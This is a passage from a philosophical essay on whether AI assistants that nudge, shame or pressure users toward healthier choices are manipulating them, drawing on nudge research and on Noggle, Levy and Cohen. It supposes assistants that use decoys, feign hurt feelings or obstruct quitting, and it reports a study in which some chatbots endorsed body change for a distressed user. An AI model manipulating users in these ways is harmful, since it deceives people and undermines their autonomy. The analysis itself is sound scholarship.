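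Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, questions whether nudges are inevitable. He notes that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a real difference, and that for many choices a wide range of equivalent wordings gives roughly the same results. Some effects also fade with practice. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, is smaller among people with trading experience. Koralus also objects that Sunstein counts things nobody designed, such as a steep hill or a full moon, as "choice architecture", which he compares to calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture.

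He concedes that people need some defaults, because they would run out of attention if they had to decide everything explicitly. For a pension, an employer can enrol staff unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they can continue. Each option has a drawback. An ordering assistant can more easily ask what the user feels like eating. It may still have to list its suggestions in some order, but it doesn't have to preselect one.

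### Setting one bias against another

A better defence is that people are already biased before they are nudged. A hungry user overrates the burger, and a patient whose uncle died during surgery may overestimate the danger of an operation. A nudge in the opposite direction could help them focus on what matters.

In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle offers a test for whether nudges that work by making something more noticeable are manipulative. If manipulation is a kind of pressure, they don't appear to be. If it is a kind of trickery, as Noggle thinks, they are manipulative only when they make a fact more noticeable than its true relevance and importance warrant.

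A note about salt beside a dish would pass this test for a user with high blood pressure, but a photograph of a blocked artery that filled the screen would probably fail. If the surgeon emphasises survival, that may bring the risk back into proportion for someone preoccupied with an uncle's death, but it could make an overconfident patient more overconfident. A surgeon who wants to correct a bias therefore has to know which one the patient has.

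In the earlier calculation, hunger made the burger seem better than the salad by 2. The default and decoy corrected for this by making the salad seem better than the burger by 2, close to its true lead of 3. This made the user's comparison more accurate but their opinion of the salad less accurate, because they had valued it correctly and now overrate it by 4.

Only the comparison matters for tonight's dinner, but the correction works only while the user is hungry. If they order after a snack and see the burger at its true value, the same default and decoy make the salad look better by 7, and they might pay far too much for it. An assistant could instead mention that burgers tend to look better to hungry people. The user could then correct for this themselves when they're hungry and not when they aren't.

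A choice can therefore be better calibrated and still be manipulated. Highlighting a neglected fact shows the user a reason they had underweighted, whereas the decoy draws their attention to a dish that doesn't merit it and leads to the right result because one error happens to offset another.

### Nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms meant to respond to such reasons. He treats many defaults and frames as implicit recommendations. An employer that makes a pension plan the default suggests that employees should have one, and a surgeon who talks about survival suggests that the operation is worth having. It is often rational to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more than you do.

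One of Levy's examples involves lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% said yes. When the researchers said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, reasoning that only clinical information should decide the matter. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

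In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Weighing advice by its source plausibly meets this test. But a process that meets it can still go wrong. Voters slightly favour the candidate at the top of a ballot, even where officials draw the order by lot. Levy thinks this happens because voters take the order as a recommendation, although nobody has made one. He says the mechanism is still a reasoning mechanism, but its input is a bad reason.

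That seems right, but then the defence of a default depends on where the default came from. A user who keeps a preselected dish is following advice if a nutritionist chose it, but if software chose it because it increased orders in a test, there may be no advice to follow. Implicit advice is also hard to question. A patient whose surgeon says "I recommend the operation" can ask why, but one who hears "90% survival" may not realise there is a recommendation to question.

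The decoy is harder to defend under Levy's account. Listing a dish on a menu normally implies that someone thinks it is worth ordering at that price, but nobody thinks this about the small bowl. Levy accepts that nudges can threaten autonomy by presenting bad reasons, and he compares such nudges to lies. By his standard, the decoy is therefore objectionable even when it leads to a good dinner.

Geoff Keeling argues that Levy fails to show that even nudges toward better reasoning respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replies in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling shows at most that certain uses of such nudges may threaten autonomy. Both could accept that much depends on how an assistant presents its default.

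*Reason Defaults* tests one way of making the recommendation explicit. A reason default is a preselected option that suits most people, shown with an explanation of why it does and who should choose something else. It is meant to help people with unusual interests, whom an ordinary default may misguide. In the meal case, the assistant might say that it selected the bowl because most people who want a light dinner like it, but that anyone who has just been for a long run may prefer the burger. Users could then check whether the reason applied to them.

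### What an optimal nudge optimises

*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) shows how a designer could calculate the best nudge for people with limited time and attention. Its model assumes that people balance the quality of a decision against the effort of making it. A person starts with uncertain beliefs about the options. Each mental operation, such as working out how filling a dish is, refines those beliefs but takes effort. Eventually the person stops thinking and takes whichever option looks best. Formally, this is a metalevel Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the states are beliefs and the actions are mental operations.

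A nudge alters this process, for example by making some of the thinking easier. The designer specifies a set of possible nudges, scores each one with an objective function, and picks the highest scorer. Callaway and colleagues give three possible objectives:

$$f_{\text{action}}=E[\pi(a^*\mid b)]$$

$$f_{\text{utility}}=E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid b)\,EU(a)\Big]$$

$$f_{\text{meta}}=E\Big[\sum_t r(b_t,c_t)\Big]$$

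Here *b* is what the person believes when they stop thinking, and *π(a|b)* is the probability that they then choose option *a*. The first objective is the chance that they choose *a\**, the option the designer wants, such as registering as an organ donor. The second is the expected utility *EU* of whatever they choose. The third measures the quality of the decision minus the effort of making it. It adds up a reward *r* over every step, where *b<sub>t</sub>* is the person's belief at step *t* and *c<sub>t</sub>* is what they do next. The reward is negative for each piece of thinking and equals the expected utility of the choice at the last step.

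They used the third objective in an experiment with 150 people recruited online. In each game, participants chose among six options with three possible payoffs each. Some payoffs were visible, and participants could reveal the others by clicking, at a cost of one point per click. The optimal nudge cut the cost of revealing selected payoffs by six points in total, and a comparison condition made the same total cut for randomly chosen payoffs. People earned an average of 89.66 points per game after costs with the optimal nudge, compared with 81.55 with the random cuts. They also spent less on clicking, 3.48 points instead of 3.99.

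Their later paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), uses the same approach to explain the effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. In one experiment, participants saw six payoffs from the start. In one condition, all six were random. In the others, three were random and the other three were either the most extreme values or values selected by the model. The optimal nudges improved decisions more than intuitive methods did.

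Nothing in these objectives identifies manipulation. Suppose a user knows nothing about two dishes and assumes each scores 5 for taste and 5 for health. In fact, the salad scores 3 for taste and 9 for health, and the burger scores 8 and 2, so the salad is better, with a total of 12 to the burger's 10. The assistant can display one score, and the user won't look up the others.

| Score displayed | How the dishes look | What the user orders | True value |
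|---|---|---|---|
| Salad's health, 9 | Salad 14, burger 10 | Salad | 12 |
| Burger's health, 2 | Salad 10, burger 7 | Salad | 12 |
| Salad's taste, 3 | Burger 10, salad 8 | Burger | 10 |
| Burger's taste, 8 | Burger 13, salad 10 | Burger | 10 |

An assistant that maximises the user's utility will display one of the two health scores, and so will an assistant designed only to sell salads. An assistant working for a burger chain will display one of the taste scores. All four screens are accurate, and the formulas don't distinguish between an assistant that informs the user and one that selects facts to get a result. If a decoy also led the user to order the salad, the utility objective would rate the decoy the same as an honest fact.

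The objective that includes effort can favour cutting deliberation short. In the case where the options are equal, more thought can't improve the dinner, so the best screen is the one that gets the user to stop thinking soonest, even if it uses a decoy to do so.

The 2020 experiment restricted the optimiser to honest methods by limiting which nudges it could use. The permitted nudges could only make true information easier to find, so the optimiser couldn't invent or hide payoffs. A designer who wanted to exclude manipulation could restrict the nudges further or add a penalty to the objective, but would first need to define manipulation. Restricting nudges to true information isn't quite enough, since displaying the salad's health score makes it look better by 4 when it is better by 2.

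Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what a nudge communicates, which is the part of nudging that Levy emphasises. If people can guess the nudger's goal, they may respond to that as well. Callaway and colleagues also argue that writing down the objective makes nudging more transparent and lets users control how a system nudges them. A user who chose "healthier dinners" as the objective would have a say over the goal, but that choice would not amount to agreeing to decoys.

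People may also have their own AI agent order for them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tests language models on the same kind of game, with 300 trials per condition for each model. As its title suggests, delegating may not protect people from nudges. A restaurant's decoy might influence the agent without the user ever seeing the menu.

### How much nudges change behaviour

The ethical debate often assumes that nudges work. In a meta-analysis of over 200 studies, Mertens and colleagues found a small to medium average effect (*d* = 0.43), meaning that the nudged and comparison groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average of published studies can be too high.

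*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) found that low and negative results were largely missing, probably because nobody had published them, and concluded that nudges have limited rather than general effectiveness. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disagreed with the original interpretation.

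Some nudges may work even if the corrected average effect is near zero, because that average combines very different techniques. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The effect was 0.43 for making an option more accessible and 0.27 for highlighting information. Convenience had the largest effect, at 1.18, but that came from only three results and the interval included zero. These figures are rough and may also be affected by publication bias. Still, a default is probably more likely to change what someone eats than highlighted information is.

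The evidence on health is similarly uneven. A 2016 meta-analysis, *The efficacy of nudge theory strategies in influencing adult dietary behaviour*, found that nudges increased healthier food choices by 15.3% on average (interval 7.6% to 23.0%), but it predates the dispute over publication bias. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* examined messages about what other people do for their health and found an excess of positive results among the least precise studies, a common sign of that bias. *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening* reports generally positive effects that vary from study to study.

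These averages could hide large differences between people, which is the main argument for personalising nudges with AI. Koralus cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with self-control problems, whom they were meant to help, and more effect on people without such problems, who disliked the labels. Sunstein has suggested that AI could show each person only the nudges that help them.

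Food-ordering platforms are an obvious place to try nudging people toward healthier choices. In *Research on the expected utility of the nudge-based intervention strategy*, Dai and Wu (2025) set out to design online menus that promote healthy eating by reducing consumers' "cognitive resistance and inertia". The phrase is a little worrying, because cognitive resistance could include a considered preference for less healthy food. The Google DeepMind experiments on health supplements provide little evidence on whether tailored nudges would make people healthier, because the researchers assigned Gemini's goal without regard to what suited each participant. A trial to test this would have to compare a tailored nudge with the same nudge shown to everyone, and measure what people ate over several months.

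### Acceptance and scale

People seem fairly comfortable with mild steering. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 participants responded to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. A survey about autonomy alone would therefore have missed some of what bothered them.

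By this standard, it is probably acceptable for an assistant to suggest the bowl but not to order it without asking. A default falls somewhere in between, because the user still has to tap "order" but doesn't have to choose. A user's acceptance is also limited evidence that they weren't manipulated, because people can object only to influence they notice. A user who approves of a helpful default may not have noticed the decoy beside it.

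Koralus thinks AI changes the ethics of nudging even when each nudge is well meant, partly because it weakens accountability. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelf, so customers can discuss it and complain. If an assistant shows each user a different default, users have no shared experience to discuss. A general notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use, like a cookie banner. Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, so Koralus argues that personalised nudging is a problem by Sunstein's own standards.

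Audits could partly address this. An ordering assistant can log every default it shows, which few cafeterias do, and an auditor with access to the logs could look for patterns that no customer would see. But the public would then depend on the auditor, and on the company for complete records.

Scale also makes small effects matter. A default that changes one order in a hundred makes little difference to a single cafeteria, but across a hundred million orders it changes a million, all in a direction chosen by one company. If the company has misjudged what is healthy, its mistake affects just as many orders.

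Koralus's deeper worry is that defaults can keep people from learning. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their salary, so accepting what their employer gave them worked well. When pension systems changed, the same habit left people badly prepared. A default can suit people now and still make them less able to notice when it stops suiting them. Koralus adds that people partly discover their values by making decisions. Someone who accepts an assistant's choice of dinner for ten years may eat well but never find out what they would have come to like. Each dinner may leave them no worse off, so a test for harm applied to each order separately could miss the loss.

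This argument needs some limit, because people have always relied on set menus and other people's cooking, which frees their attention for other things. Koralus accepts that too many decisions can leave people unable to act effectively. He proposes an assistant that keeps complexity manageable and, as in Socratic dialogue, asks questions to help users reach their own judgments. Few people want that when choosing a meal, but it is more plausible for the surgeon's patient, who has one important decision to make and good reason to spend time on it.

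## Emotional pressure toward goals the user has set

An assistant can also leave the user's options unchanged but make the user feel bad about one of them. The health assistant in Klenk's example does this by telling a user to be ashamed of a meal. That user wanted help and benefited from the remark, so any objection has to be about the pressure.

Klenk doubts that particular words always mark a guilt trip. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, and we can't tell which without knowing why the speaker said it. If that's right, a company can't prevent guilt trips just by filtering out certain words.

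### Four tactics

Suppose a user who wants to lower their blood pressure has told the assistant that they'll order takeaway at most once a week. On Thursday they open the app to order their third takeaway of that week.

The assistant could, for example, accurately warn the user that each of their last two meals had more salt than their doctor recommends for a day. This may frighten the user, but the fear fits the risk. The warning becomes manipulative if the assistant distorts the risk, for example by saying that a habit doubles the chance of a disease without mentioning that the chance rises from one in 100,000 to two.

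Alternatively, the assistant could appeal to guilt in proportion to a broken commitment. If the user promised their daughter a home-cooked dinner tonight, a reminder may make them feel guilty, and a little guilt seems right. As in Barnhill's story about the embezzled money, deserved guilt doesn't seem manipulative, even when the wrong is small. The case is less clear when the user made the commitment only to themselves. People can apparently release themselves from such promises whenever they like, so breaking one may call for regret rather than guilt. The assistant can avoid the question by repeating what the user said on Sunday without suggesting how they should feel.

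Klenk's example uses inflated guilt. Guilt is usually about what a person did and shame about what kind of person they are, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" turns a judgment about a dinner into a judgment about the user. On Noggle's account of trickery, this is manipulation if the designers think the shame is excessive, but they may never have thought about it. The philosopher Marcia Baron wouldn't excuse that. She thinks people can manipulate simply by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who tries to make relatives who neglect her feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

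The last tactic is to threaten to withdraw approval: "Order that and don't expect me to cheer you on tomorrow." This can work without any false belief or excessive emotion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly hard. Faden and colleagues call this manipulation. It differs from a warning because the doctor creates the unpleasant consequence of refusing, whereas an assistant that mentions salt doesn't control salt's effect on blood pressure.

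With software, it also matters whether the threat is real. If the assistant only pretends to be hurt, the user is responding to a feeling that doesn't exist, so the tactic deceives the user as well as pressuring them. If the company has programmed the assistant to be less friendly after a lapse, the user does lose that friendliness, which could be a serious loss for someone who talks to the assistant every evening.

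The strength of the pressure doesn't show whether it is manipulative. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for the shoes. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, yet people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

### Pressure as weakness of will

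The word "manipulation" covers both trickery and pressure, which is odd because they look so different. Noggle proposes that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in manipulative pressure it is weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgment.

Suppose a user with a sore knee judges that a day's rest is worth 8 to them and a run is worth 5. Their assistant threatens to be cold if they skip the run, which would reduce the value of resting to 7. Resting is still the better choice, so if they run anyway, they have overreacted to a small penalty, and Noggle counts the pressure as manipulative. Now suppose the threat is instead the loss of a deposit worth 4. Resting is then worth only 4, so it is rational to run. Because this threat has changed which option is better, Noggle doesn't count it as manipulative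 pressure, although it may be coercion or a hard bargain.

The proposal explains a good deal about nagging and sulking, which often work even though giving in isn't worth it. But it is less successful when the pressure is toward what someone already thinks best. The user who is about to order a third takeaway judges that cooking is worth 8 and the takeaway 5, but is still tempted by the takeaway. The assistant threatens to be cold, and the user cooks. The user did what they judged best, so the threat prevented weakness of will instead of causing it. On Noggle's account of pressure, this isn't manipulation, although the same threat in the same words was manipulation when the user had a sore knee.

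Shaming the user could still be manipulation, because excessive shame is a faulty emotion and inducing it counts as trickery. But a real threat to become cold toward the user would not count as manipulation. This part of Noggle's account therefore resembles a harm condition, except that it compares the choice with the user's own judgment rather than with their welfare.

Noggle has a possible reply because, according to the encyclopedia, he suggests that his account can also be put in terms of tracking reasons. A user who cooks to avoid a cold shoulder has arguably responded to a poor reason when a good one, their blood pressure, was available. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) help explain why that might matter. In *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, they argue that many actions express something because of the reasons behind them, and that well-meaning interventions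 can undermine people's opportunities for such actions. Cooking for a daughter because of a promise expresses something about the relationship, while cooking because an app might sulk doesn't, or not as clearly. On this reply, the case would count as manipulation, but the user's mistake would no longer be weakness of will.

Cohen's objection to Noggle rests on a similar case. You can't decide between two options, though everyone can see that one is better by your own standards and that you'll end up choosing it. A friend worries that the better option will disappear while you hesitate, so they rush and prod you until you shout that you'll take it. Cohen calls this manipulation by pressure, although you made no mistake and didn't act against your judgment. Noggle could say that the friend made you more anxious than the situation warranted, which would be trickery. But if the friend caused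 exactly as much anxiety as the risk of losing the option warranted, the prodding would still look like pressure, though people may disagree about whether it was manipulative.

Another of Cohen's cases, borrowed from Barnhill, is harder to explain away. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you discuss it, your partner asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. Going is now better than disappointing them, so you rightly give in. An assistant could do much the same by messaging the user's daughter that dinner will be home-cooked. Most people would object to being cornered like this, even into a sensible decision.

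Cohen adds that giving in to social pressure is sometimes healthy, because other people may see something we don't before they can explain it. A user might reasonably take a good coach's disappointment as a sign of this. It's much less reasonable to take a programmed message that way if the company chose it because it brings people back to the app.

The dispute continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies list an exchange between Noggle and Cohen and say that four other authors will comment on it in March 2027.

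Another problem with relying on the user's better judgment is that temptation may change it. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman discusses Richard Holton's view that temptation often shifts what people judge best as well as what they want. Holton thinks a resolution guards against this by pairing an intention to do something with a second intention to keep to the first. Liberman develops the objection that resolutions, as Holton describes them, don't protect people from temptation.

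If Holton is right about temptation, a hungry user may sincerely believe on Thursday evening that a third takeaway is the best choice. Pressure to cook would then push them to act against their current judgment, and Noggle's account could count it as manipulative. If hunger had changed what they wanted but not their judgment, the same pressure wouldn't count. An assistant can't reliably tell which has happened from a few taps on a screen. Someone also has to decide whether the user's judgment was better on Thursday or on Sunday.

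### Consent and self-binding

The usual model for this choice is the story of Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they keep rowing. The crew seem right to follow the earlier order, because Ulysses gave it while he was thinking clearly and foresaw that the song would make him contradict it.

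Cohen observes that people manipulate themselves all the time, for instance by setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast so that they rush out of bed. A user who asks an assistant for harsh reminders about takeaways is doing something similar, though more elaborate.

Consent can change what an act is, or only whether it is wrong. Taking a bicycle that the owner has given you isn't theft. A surgeon who operates with a patient's consent still cuts the patient, but doesn't assault them. Manipulation is more like the surgery if we define it by how the influence works. If the reminder makes the user feel far more shame than a takeaway deserves, it is still manipulative when the user has asked for it, because the request doesn't make the shame fitting. The request does remove much of the wrong. The encyclopedia gives comparable examples in games, where players trick one another, and in drama, which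 plays on the audience's emotions, and suggests that manipulation of this sort may not be wrong at all.

Sometimes consent removes the manipulation too, because it changes how the user interprets the message. Someone who chose a "drill sergeant" setting may take "You should be ashamed of yourself" as a joke and feel no shame, so that the message is only a rude reminder of their diet.

A user who asks only for help with a goal presumably expects reminders, but hasn't asked to be shamed. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This would explain why a library user has more reason to complain about a librarian's taunts than an athlete has to complain about a coach's. People have had little time to settle such terms with chat assistants. Klenk thinks that some users may willingly adopt health assistants that use manipulative tactics,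 and leaves open whether their consent makes the tactics permissible. An assistant can at least ask what tone the user wants before it starts, and the answer would be better evidence of consent than a clause in the terms of service.

The hardest case is a user who wrote "don't let me quit" in January and writes "stop" in March. The user may know more in March than they did in January. If the goal is a diet, for example, they may have a good reason to give it up, such as illness, pregnancy or the discovery that it makes them miserable. Their situation also differs from that of Ulysses begging at the mast, a tempting comparison for designers, because Ulysses faced certain death and needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the Sirens, while a diet can last for years.

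The circumstances of the request also matter. A user who types "Leave me alone tonight" halfway through placing an order is more like Ulysses begging at the mast than one who types "I've decided to stop this" on a quiet Sunday afternoon. Users who expect to waver could ask in advance for the assistant to wait a day before accepting a decision to quit, which would respect both instructions fairly well. Without such an arrangement, the assistant should follow the latest request, because it can't reliably distinguish temptation from a change of mind, and its maker may earn more if it treats every attempt to quit as temptation. Klenk describes a design known as a "roach motel", which makes a service so tiring to cancel that people stay, often knowing exactly what is being done to them. An assistant that answered every attempt to leave with a reminder of the user's promise in January would be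 much the same.

Continued use isn't strong evidence of consent either. Klenk imagines a system that changes what users count as manipulation, so that they come to see its tactics as legitimate.

### Studies of apps and chatbots

Companies have extensively tested streaks, the counters that show how many days in a row someone has used an app. According to Lenny Distilled, an unofficial digest of interviews, Jackson Shuttleworth of the language-learning app Duolingo described more than 600 streak experiments over four years. He reported a large jump in retention when users went from a one-day streak to a two-day streak, with further gains up to day seven, when "loss aversion kicks in". These figures are weak evidence that streaks help users, because people who reach day seven may have been keener to begin with, and retention measures whether they come back, not how much they learn.

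Duolingo also uses tactics closer to the coach's. The Decision Lab's *Streak Creep* describes messages to lapsed users that read "You made Duo sad", with a picture of the app's owl looking disappointed. The article calls this an attempt to weaponize guilt, but gives no data on whether the messages work or upset anyone. Most adults presumably know the owl has no feelings, but they may feel a twinge anyway. The message would then be a case of inflated guilt, though a very mild and half-joking one.

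A broken streak can also discourage people from continuing. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's research magazine, describes seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants. One used data from a university fitness programme, and the others simulated apps for exercise, language learning and games. Participants were much more likely to continue when the app's log highlighted an intact streak than when it highlighted a broken one, even if they had done the same amount beforehand. This is good evidence that the display affects behaviour. It also suggests a risk for someone pursuing their own fitness goal, because one missed day does little to their fitness but may weaken their motivation once the app draws attention to it.

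None of this shows what happens when an assistant shames someone. The Google DeepMind experiments come a little closer, because they linked appeals to fear or guilt with less change. But the researchers chose the goals, so the link may not hold for people who want to change.

*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to a distressed user, but not whether they use guilt or shame. Lee sent scripted messages to Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. In one version, the user says they felt as if they were dying that day, then asks how to lose weight so that people will stop looking down on them, mentioning appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran this version 100 times on each model. Each model told the user in at least 90 runs that changing their body wouldn't solve the underlying problem. GPT and Grok still gave advice that treated physical change as a solution in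 all 100 runs, while Claude never did.

Lee used the same script every time, with settings that minimise variation, so the 100 runs are more like repeats of one conversation than a sample of 100 users. No real person took part, so the study can't show whether any reply helped. The script does give a reason to be cautious about relying on consent. A user who feels this way might well ask an assistant to be harsh with them, and the request might come from the same distress as the wish to lose weight. An assistant that complied would confirm their belief that they deserve contempt.

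Lee draws on earlier research which found that people tend to resist or disengage from a message when they feel their autonomy is under threat. Shaming could therefore fail even by the designers' standards. Lee suggests an alternative from motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor offers a reluctant client other ways of seeing the situation instead of confronting them. In the takeaway example, an assistant might ask what had made this week harder than the last. Lee's test doesn't address whether that would work better than shame for someone who wants to be pushed.

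Apps have enough users to test how emotional pressure affects people pursuing their own goals. Bowen's 2026 field study of meditation goals, which involved no emotional pressure, covered 18,559 Spotify users. A trial of similar size could randomly assign consenting users to neutral, proportionate or shaming reminders. Researchers would need to measure progress toward the goal and distress over several months. They would also need to follow up users who deleted the app, since some would have left because the messages made them miserable and others because they had reached their goal.

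## Whether manipulation that helps its target is wrong

A trial could show whether shaming messages help people keep to their diets, but not whether it is acceptable to send them. Many philosophers think that manipulation can wrong people even when it does them good. Robert Noggle gives the usual argument for this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It has two premises:

1. If harm to the target were the only thing that made manipulation wrong, manipulation that helps its target could not be even pro tanto wrong.
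2. Some manipulation that helps its target is pro tanto wrong.

It follows that harm to the target is not the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. Noggle points out that nobody settles the dispute about nudges just by showing that nudges benefit people. This is good evidence of what people think, but someone who believes that only harm matters can reply that those people are confused, so the argument needs convincing cases.

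### Absolute, pro tanto and presumptive wrongness

Calling an act pro tanto wrong is a fairly mild criticism, because an act can be right overall even when there is a moral reason against it. Noggle imagines a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, the interrogator would have to let the bomb go off, which few people would accept. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, saving the city justifies it, but the interrogator should still prefer an honest method that would work as well.

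Manipulation might instead be presumptively wrong, or "prima facie" wrong, as philosophers usually say, meaning that it is wrong unless something about the situation cancels the presumption. A poker player who bluffs, for example, has done nothing that needs an excuse. If the presumption is also cancelled in the terrorist's case, the interrogator has no moral reason to look for an honest method. Marcia Baron combines these ideas, arguing that the presumption is sometimes cancelled and that other reasons can outweigh it when it isn't.

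One way to tell whether a wrong has been outweighed or cancelled is to ask what the manipulator owes the other person afterwards. Parmer (2024) compares breaking a promise with making an arrest in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to the philosopher Sophie Gibert. If you break a promise to save many lives, you have done the right thing, but the promise still counted and you may owe someone an apology. If the police lock up a hostage taker, they don't owe him an apology, because he has forfeited his claim to be left alone.

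The argument against harm-only accounts requires only that some helpful manipulation be pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. Examples of innocent manipulation therefore don't refute the argument, and neither do examples where manipulating someone was the best thing to do.

### Helping someone on balance

In the coach case, the user ends up healthier but also feels ashamed, which is unpleasant in itself. Someone who thinks that only harm matters can say that the remark was pro tanto wrong because it hurt, and that the user's better health outweighed the hurt. So if "helps" only means that the target comes out ahead on balance, the first premise is false, because manipulation that helps can still be pro tanto wrong on a harm-only account.

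The argument needs a case where the target loses nothing in any respect. The meal case comes close, because the decoy doesn't hurt and we can suppose the user enjoys the healthier dish as much as they would have enjoyed the other. The equal-options case would also work, except that the user gains nothing from it.

In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin rejects harm-based accounts using the case of Mildred, who has dementia and an infection and refuses to go to hospital. She often mistakes her son Nathaniel for her late husband. Nathaniel waits until she calls him by his father's name, then pretends to be his father and tells her he would like her to go, and she agrees. Nathaniel has clearly manipulated her but probably hasn't harmed her. But Mildred can't respond to the reasons for treatment, so many people will think he did nothing wrong. The case shows that manipulation can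 be harmless, but it is weak evidence that harmless manipulation can be wrong.

### The abusive partner and the uninvited nap

In another of Noggle's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Noggle finds it plausible that Irving acts rightly on balance but still does something pro tanto wrong, because helping Tonya without manipulation would have been morally preferable.

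This preference may only reflect an expectation that honesty will turn out better. An honest conversation might strengthen Tonya's resolve for the next time she wavers, whereas she might discover a trick and trust Irving less. To remove these differences, suppose that Irving can make one of two phone calls, which are equally certain to keep Tonya away and will have the same effects afterwards. In one, he reminds her why she left. In the other, he lies that her friends will drop her if she goes back. It seems clear that he should make the honest call, and since the results are the same, something other than harm must count against the lie.

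A good part of the intuition against helpful manipulation may be an intuition against deception. Suppose that Irving, instead of lying, truthfully mentions that an old rival of Tonya's has predicted she will go back. Tonya stays away out of spite, as he intended. He has manipulated her without saying anything false. Reminding her why she left still seems a little better, but the preference is much weaker than when he lies, and some people may not have it at all.

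The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of a harmless wrong. While Victor is at work, Albert enters Victor's house and takes a nap in his bed. Albert damages nothing, and Victor never finds out. Victor is no worse off, but most people would say that Albert has wronged him. In a variant from writing on criminal law, the victim benefits. A man slips into the house of a friend who is struggling to stay sober and removes the whisky the friend has just bought. The friend takes its disappearance as a sign that he should keep trying, but the man has still stolen the whisky.

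These cases count against the general principle that an act can't wrong someone without harming them, but they don't show that using a decoy is like napping in someone's house without permission. A house has an owner and a clear boundary, and other people can easily stay out of it. But people influence one another's reasoning all day without asking, and couldn't live together if they didn't. Anyone who thinks harmless manipulation is wrong still has to explain what makes it wrong.

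### Lost autonomy

The usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Medical ethicists rely on a similar idea when they say that a patient whose doctor manipulated them hasn't validly consented.

Sarah Buss thinks that autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators normally need their targets to choose, and the decoy in the meal case achieves nothing until the user compares the dishes and taps "order". Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since people often use it in courtship and may even need to.

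Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that autonomy requires more than being able to choose. A driver with a false map chooses every turn and still doesn't get where they want to go. False beliefs can likewise reduce people's autonomy by keeping them from ends they have chosen. This describes well what a con artist does to a victim, but it doesn't fit Tonya, because Irving helped her do what she had already decided to do. On courtship, defenders can say that any kind of manipulation that autonomous people would consent to isn't wrong.

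Manipulation can also increase someone's autonomy. Noggle imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy could accept that the teacher did nothing wrong. They could also say that the manipulation was pro tanto wrong because it briefly reduced the student's autonomy, but justified because it increased her autonomy in the long run. This second answer would also be plausible in Tonya's case, provided that Irving's call briefly reduced her autonomy.

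Whether manipulation undermines a person's autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and Gorin argues that the most plausible theories are all compatible with manipulation. On one influential theory, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to act on. A manipulator can satisfy this condition by changing both a desire and the person's attitude toward it. On other theories, autonomy also depends on whether the person resisted the process that produced the desire, or would have resisted it if they had paid attention. But whether someone resists depends on their other attitudes, which a manipulator may also have shaped.

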